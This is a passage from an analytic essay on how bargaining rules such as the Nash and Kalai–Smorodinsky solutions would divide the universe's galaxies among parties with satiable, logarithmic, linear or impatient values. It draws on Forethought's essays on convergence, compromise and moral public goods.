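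Suppose 0.01% of resources brings humans to exactly 0.9 of their ideal, and the rest would add the last tenth at a constant rate. The Nash solution and relative utilitarianism would both give humans only the 0.01%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give both parties the same fraction of their ideal, which means giving humans about 9% of everything. This lowers the utilitarians by about 9 percentage points of their ideal and raises humans by about one.

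Bostrom and Shulman also suggest some minimum shares. They think there are plausible arguments for these, though the arguments get weaker from one to the next. One is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person. By Ord's estimates, each person would get between 1 million and 100 million stars, yet the shares of 8 billion people would add up to less than 0.001% of the total.

### Slow satiation

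Values can have diminishing returns without being cheap to satisfy. Suppose Ben's utility from x units of resource is ln(1 + x), so that once he has more than a few units, every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If the whole supply is N units and Ada's values are linear, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires

ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + N) = 1 − x/N.

The table gives Ben's share of the supply under this rule and the other two.

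| Supply | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | Sum of scaled utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ units | 10.8% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 10²⁰ units | 6.1% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Ben's share falls as the supply grows, but the amount he gets rises from about 108 million units to 6 billion billion. With the exponential curve used earlier, where an amount c brought Ben to 63% of his ideal, the same increase in supply would raise his amount only from 17.8c to 42.3c. Ben has diminishing returns under both curves, but only the exponential curve leaves almost everything to Ada.

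The logarithmic share also declines extremely slowly. To a close approximation, Ben's share is s when the supply is 1/s raised to the power 1/s. He gets 10% of a supply of 10¹⁰ units, and his share doesn't fall to 1% until the supply reaches 10²⁰⁰ units, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

His share depends on the unit, because the 1 in ln(1 + x) determines where his curve starts to bend. If the unit is a star and there are 10²² of them, he gets 5.7% of the universe. If it is a galaxy and there are 20 billion, he gets 9.8%. The difference is more than 800 million galaxies, and it depends on how Ben feels about his first few stars. (Bostrom and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, which would move the first figure only slightly.)

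### When satisfied parties turn to what is left

The research organisation Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to doubt that easily satisfied parties would stay easily satisfied. It belongs to a series that MacAskill introduced in *Better Futures* (2025).

People have several kinds of preference at once. Comfort and safety matter less as a person gets richer, but a wish for more happy lives, more copies of oneself or more galaxies to collect may fade slowly or not at all. Someone millions of times richer than we are would already be comfortable and would spend nearly everything on the wishes that don't fade. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill says that many groups might therefore come to value resources linearly, and that mutually beneficial trade is much less likely between such groups.

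Another essay in the series, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, calls a moral view unbounded if, like total utilitarianism, it sets no limit in principle on how much value there could be, and bounded if it does set one. But a bargaining rule depends on the shape of each view's value curve over the galaxies that the parties can reach. An unbounded view still has an ideal point if those galaxies are finite in number, and a bounded view can be nearly linear over all of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* explains why. If the universe contains far more good than anyone here can affect, everything within our reach covers only a short stretch of the curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

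The scaling in bargaining rules makes the change from satiable to linear values abrupt. Take the Ben who reaches 0.9 of his ideal with 1% of the galaxies and gains the last tenth evenly from the rest. If he and the linear Ada both start with nothing, he gets 1% under the Nash solution and 9% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Now suppose he already owns his 1% and keeps it if the talks fail, while Ada still has nothing. The first 0.9 is no longer part of his gain. All he has left to bargain for is a faint, even interest in the remaining galaxies, and the rules give that as much weight as Ada's interest in them. They divide the remaining 99% equally, and Ben ends up with 50.5%. (With unlimited ideals, he gets 50.3%.)

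So if Ada waits until Ben is comfortable, she loses about half the universe under the Nash solution and about 40% of it under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if people bargained now under the Nash solution, those with mixed preferences might get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are rich, they would bargain only over what they value linearly.

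It's hard to say how many people would change like this. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. They see this as weak evidence that extra wealth doesn't make people spend a larger fraction of it altruistically. But selfish wants can also be unlimited, and a billionaire who always wants more monuments to himself is as difficult a rival for Ada as one who always wants there to be more happy strangers.

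Linear parties might also end up with most of the galaxies even if they are rare at first. Forethought expects cautious parties to trade distant resources, which someone else might already occupy, for safer ones near Earth. Such trades needn't harm the cautious parties, who get what they wanted, but later bargains over distant galaxies would then mostly be between parties like Ada.

### What linear parties can still trade

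MacAskill and Moorhouse don't rule out linear parties benefiting each other, since the same resources can sometimes serve two aims. If one party cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are blissful and wise. Suppose a galaxy used this way gives each party a fraction h of the value it would give if devoted to that party's aim alone. If they use every galaxy this way, each party gets h of its ideal, compared with half if they divided the galaxies equally. The joint project is worthwhile only if h is above 0.5, and it can at most double what each party gets.

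By drawing lots, n parties can each secure 1/n of their ideal in expectation, so no agreement can multiply everyone's result by more than n. Forethought notes that 100 parties could come close to that limit only with a single good that is nearly perfect by 100 different standards.

Having similar aims doesn't necessarily help parties trade. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different deities, while Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both deities.

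### Near and far, soon and late

Linear parties can also trade if they care about different places or times. Suppose the galaxies form a near block and a far block. Ben is impatient, so the near block provides 0.9 of his ideal and the far block 0.1. Ada is patient and gets 0.5 from each. If they split both blocks equally, each gets half of their ideal.

They can do better if Ben takes his galaxies from the near block. If he gets a fraction n of it and Ada gets everything else, his utility is 0.9n and hers is 1 − 0.5n. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes these equal, which gives Ben about 71% of the near block and puts both at 64% of their ideal. The Nash solution and relative utilitarianism give him the whole near block, which leaves him at 0.9 and Ada at 0.5. Ada would get the same from an equal split, so Ben gets all the benefit of the trade under those two rules.

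Ben can gain by hiding his impatience. If he reports weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 91% of the near block, which is worth 0.82 to him under his true weights.

If Ada were as impatient as Ben, they would have nothing to trade, and each would get half of their ideal no matter how steeply they discounted the future. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that more people may become patient if they expect to live extremely long lives, or if stable institutions make promises about the distant future believable. This would reduce the gains from trade by making people's discount rates more alike.

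For now, people with ordinary impatience would consider most of the universe nearly worthless. Someone who discounts by 1% a year values a benefit a thousand years away at less than a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. The Andromeda galaxy, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, so reaching it would take at least 2.5 million years. Even at a discount rate of one part in 100,000 a year, a benefit that far in the future would be worth about one 70-billionth of the same benefit today.

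This makes agreement easy between an impatient party and a patient one. If Ben cares only about the Milky Way, giving each party the same fraction of their ideal leaves him with practically all of it and Ada with practically everything else, so both come within about one part in 20 billion of their ideal. Bostrom and Shulman expect something similar for total utilitarianism. Because it doesn't favour any place or time, any influence it has might mostly affect distant galaxies in the distant future.

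The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution handles this case badly if many people want the same nearby resources. Suppose ten impatient people each want the Milky Way and value other galaxies only very slightly. None of them can get much more than a tenth of their ideal without leaving another with less, so the rule limits Ada to about a tenth of hers too. She gets 2 billion galaxies, and the other 18 billion go to ten people who barely care about them. The Nash solution would give Ada practically all the distant galaxies and divide the Milky Way among the others.

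### Discounting someone else's ideal

In these examples, each party's discounting is part of its own preferences. A rule could instead impose a discount by giving distant resources less weight in the calculation of a party's best outcome, however much that party values them.

Suppose the rule applies Ben's discount to Ada's ideal, so that a distant galaxy counts for a ninth of a near one. Ada still gets 0.5 from each block, but the rule now measures her against an ideal of 0.556 instead of 1. Equal fractions require

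0.9n = (1 − 0.5n) / 0.556,

which gives Ben the whole near block. Ada falls from 64% of her true ideal to 50%, so she loses everything she had gained from the trade. If the rule left the far block out of her ideal altogether, Ben would get 9% of that block as well. Ada would end up at 45%, less than she could expect from tossing a coin for the universe.

Applying Ben's discount to Ada's actual share as well as her ideal would fix that unfairness but could be wasteful. The rule would then treat the two as having identical preferences and might give each half of both blocks, even though both would be better off if Ben took more of the near block and Ada took more of the far one.

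The best argument for an imposed discount is probably that distant galaxies are uncertain, since someone else may already have settled them. But this uncertainty lowers the value of both the galaxies Ada receives and her ideal, so it gives no reason to discount only the ideal. Someone might also hold that a claim to matter nobody will reach for billions of years is weaker than a claim to nearby matter. That is a view about entitlement and needs the same kind of defence as any other limit on claims. Patient parties have no reason to accept it, because the parties disagree about how much the distant future matters.

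### A good that everyone values a little

Forethought describes a case in which linear parties have much more to gain. A million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. Each person values their own copies 1,000 times as much as this common good and gives almost no value to anyone else's copies. Forethought calls the common good a moral public good, a term from the researcher Paul Christiano, because people want it to exist for moral reasons and all of them benefit no matter who provides it.

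Each person's ideal is a million galaxies full of copies of themselves. If everyone makes copies, each person gets one galaxy's worth, a millionth of the ideal. If everyone funds the common good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is worth a thousandth of the ideal. Everyone is then 1,000 times better off by their own standards, without anyone becoming less selfish.

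For n people who value their own copies k times as much as the common good, let c be the fraction of the galaxies devoted to the common good, and let everyone share the rest equally. Each person's fraction of ideal is then

c/k + (1 − c)/n.

This is a straight line in c, so the best choice is to give the common good every galaxy if n is greater than k, and none if n is smaller. When n is greater than k, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Nash solution and relative utilitarianism all give it every galaxy. The shared aim also breaks relative utilitarianism's tie, because the sum of scaled utilities is 1 for any division among private copies and 1,000 for the common good.

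In this example, a person who already owned more than a thousandth of the galaxies would be better off with no deal than with one that devoted everything to the common good. Someone who owned everything would never fund the common good, so Forethought argues for distributing power widely.

In a second example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each and value their own copies 5 billion times as much as the common good. They also have basic needs with steeply diminishing returns. Acting alone, each spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on copies. Acting together, each spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the common good. On Forethought's figures, cooperating raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. The gain is much smaller than in the first example because the number of people is only twice the ratio k.

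### What may prevent agreement

Each of the million galaxy owners would do best by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. An owner who secretly makes copies while everyone else funds the common good gains 0.1%, but if every owner does this, they all lose 99.9%. In 1962 the economist Milton Friedman described the same problem in poverty relief, where people who would happily contribute if everyone else did may not give without that assurance.

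Governments solve free-riding by taxing everyone, including people who don't value what the taxes pay for. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes once advanced AI made promises enforceable, but concluded that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. A person might alter their own mind to stop valuing the common good, and so no longer owe anything for it. The cooperation between distant civilizations that Treutlein studies avoids the problem, because people who treat their own choice as evidence of what others will choose can't expect to keep their galaxies while the others give up theirs.

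Pooling resources with a smaller group can be a better deal than pooling with everyone. Forethought imagines 10 billion people, of whom 1 billion are nationalists for the same nation. A nationalist values a unit spent on the nation at a hundredth of a unit spent on their own copies, and a unit spent on the common good at a ten-thousandth. Pooling with fellow nationalists multiplies the value of a contribution by a billion, and pooling with everyone multiplies it by 10 billion, so each unit a nationalist contributes is worth ten times as much to them in the smaller group.

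The bargaining rules give different results in this case. Suppose the other 9 billion people value the common good as the nationalists do but don't care about the nation, and nobody has a fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allocates nothing to the nation, because the nationalists already benefit from the common good as much as everyone else, and any spending on the nation would put them ahead. The Nash solution allocates about 9% to it. Nationalists who already controlled a tenth of the resources would reject the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, since they could do ten times better alone.

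People may also fail to respond to the better terms that an agreement offers. To show how, Forethought models a person as two parts that divide the person's income according to the Nash solution. One part cares only about private goods, and the other only about spending on the common good. If their utilities have the same mathematical form, the income is split in a fixed ratio, however rich the person is and however much good each dollar does. Forethought thinks this resembles how people give to charity today. But if the private part's utility is logarithmic and the other part's is linear, the bargain is the same as the one between Ben and Ada in the table, so the private share shrinks as income grows.

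With other kinds of diminishing returns, Forethought found that coordination still helped or at least did no harm, but that spreading resources widely could reduce spending on the common good. A million owners who can't coordinate may fund less of it than a single owner would, because the single owner runs out of private uses for the resources sooner.

Threats could spoil even a bargain between two parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that one group might commit to creating something another group hates unless it gets more resources. Suppose that Ada and Ben have linear values, and Ada can threaten, at no cost to herself, to create something as bad for Ben as owning the universe would be good. His disagreement utility falls from 0 to −1, while hers stays at 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives Ada two thirds of the galaxies, and the Nash solution gives her all of them. If they instead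 measured gains from what each would do without any thought of bargaining, each would again get half, but Ben would need some way to hold Ada to that.
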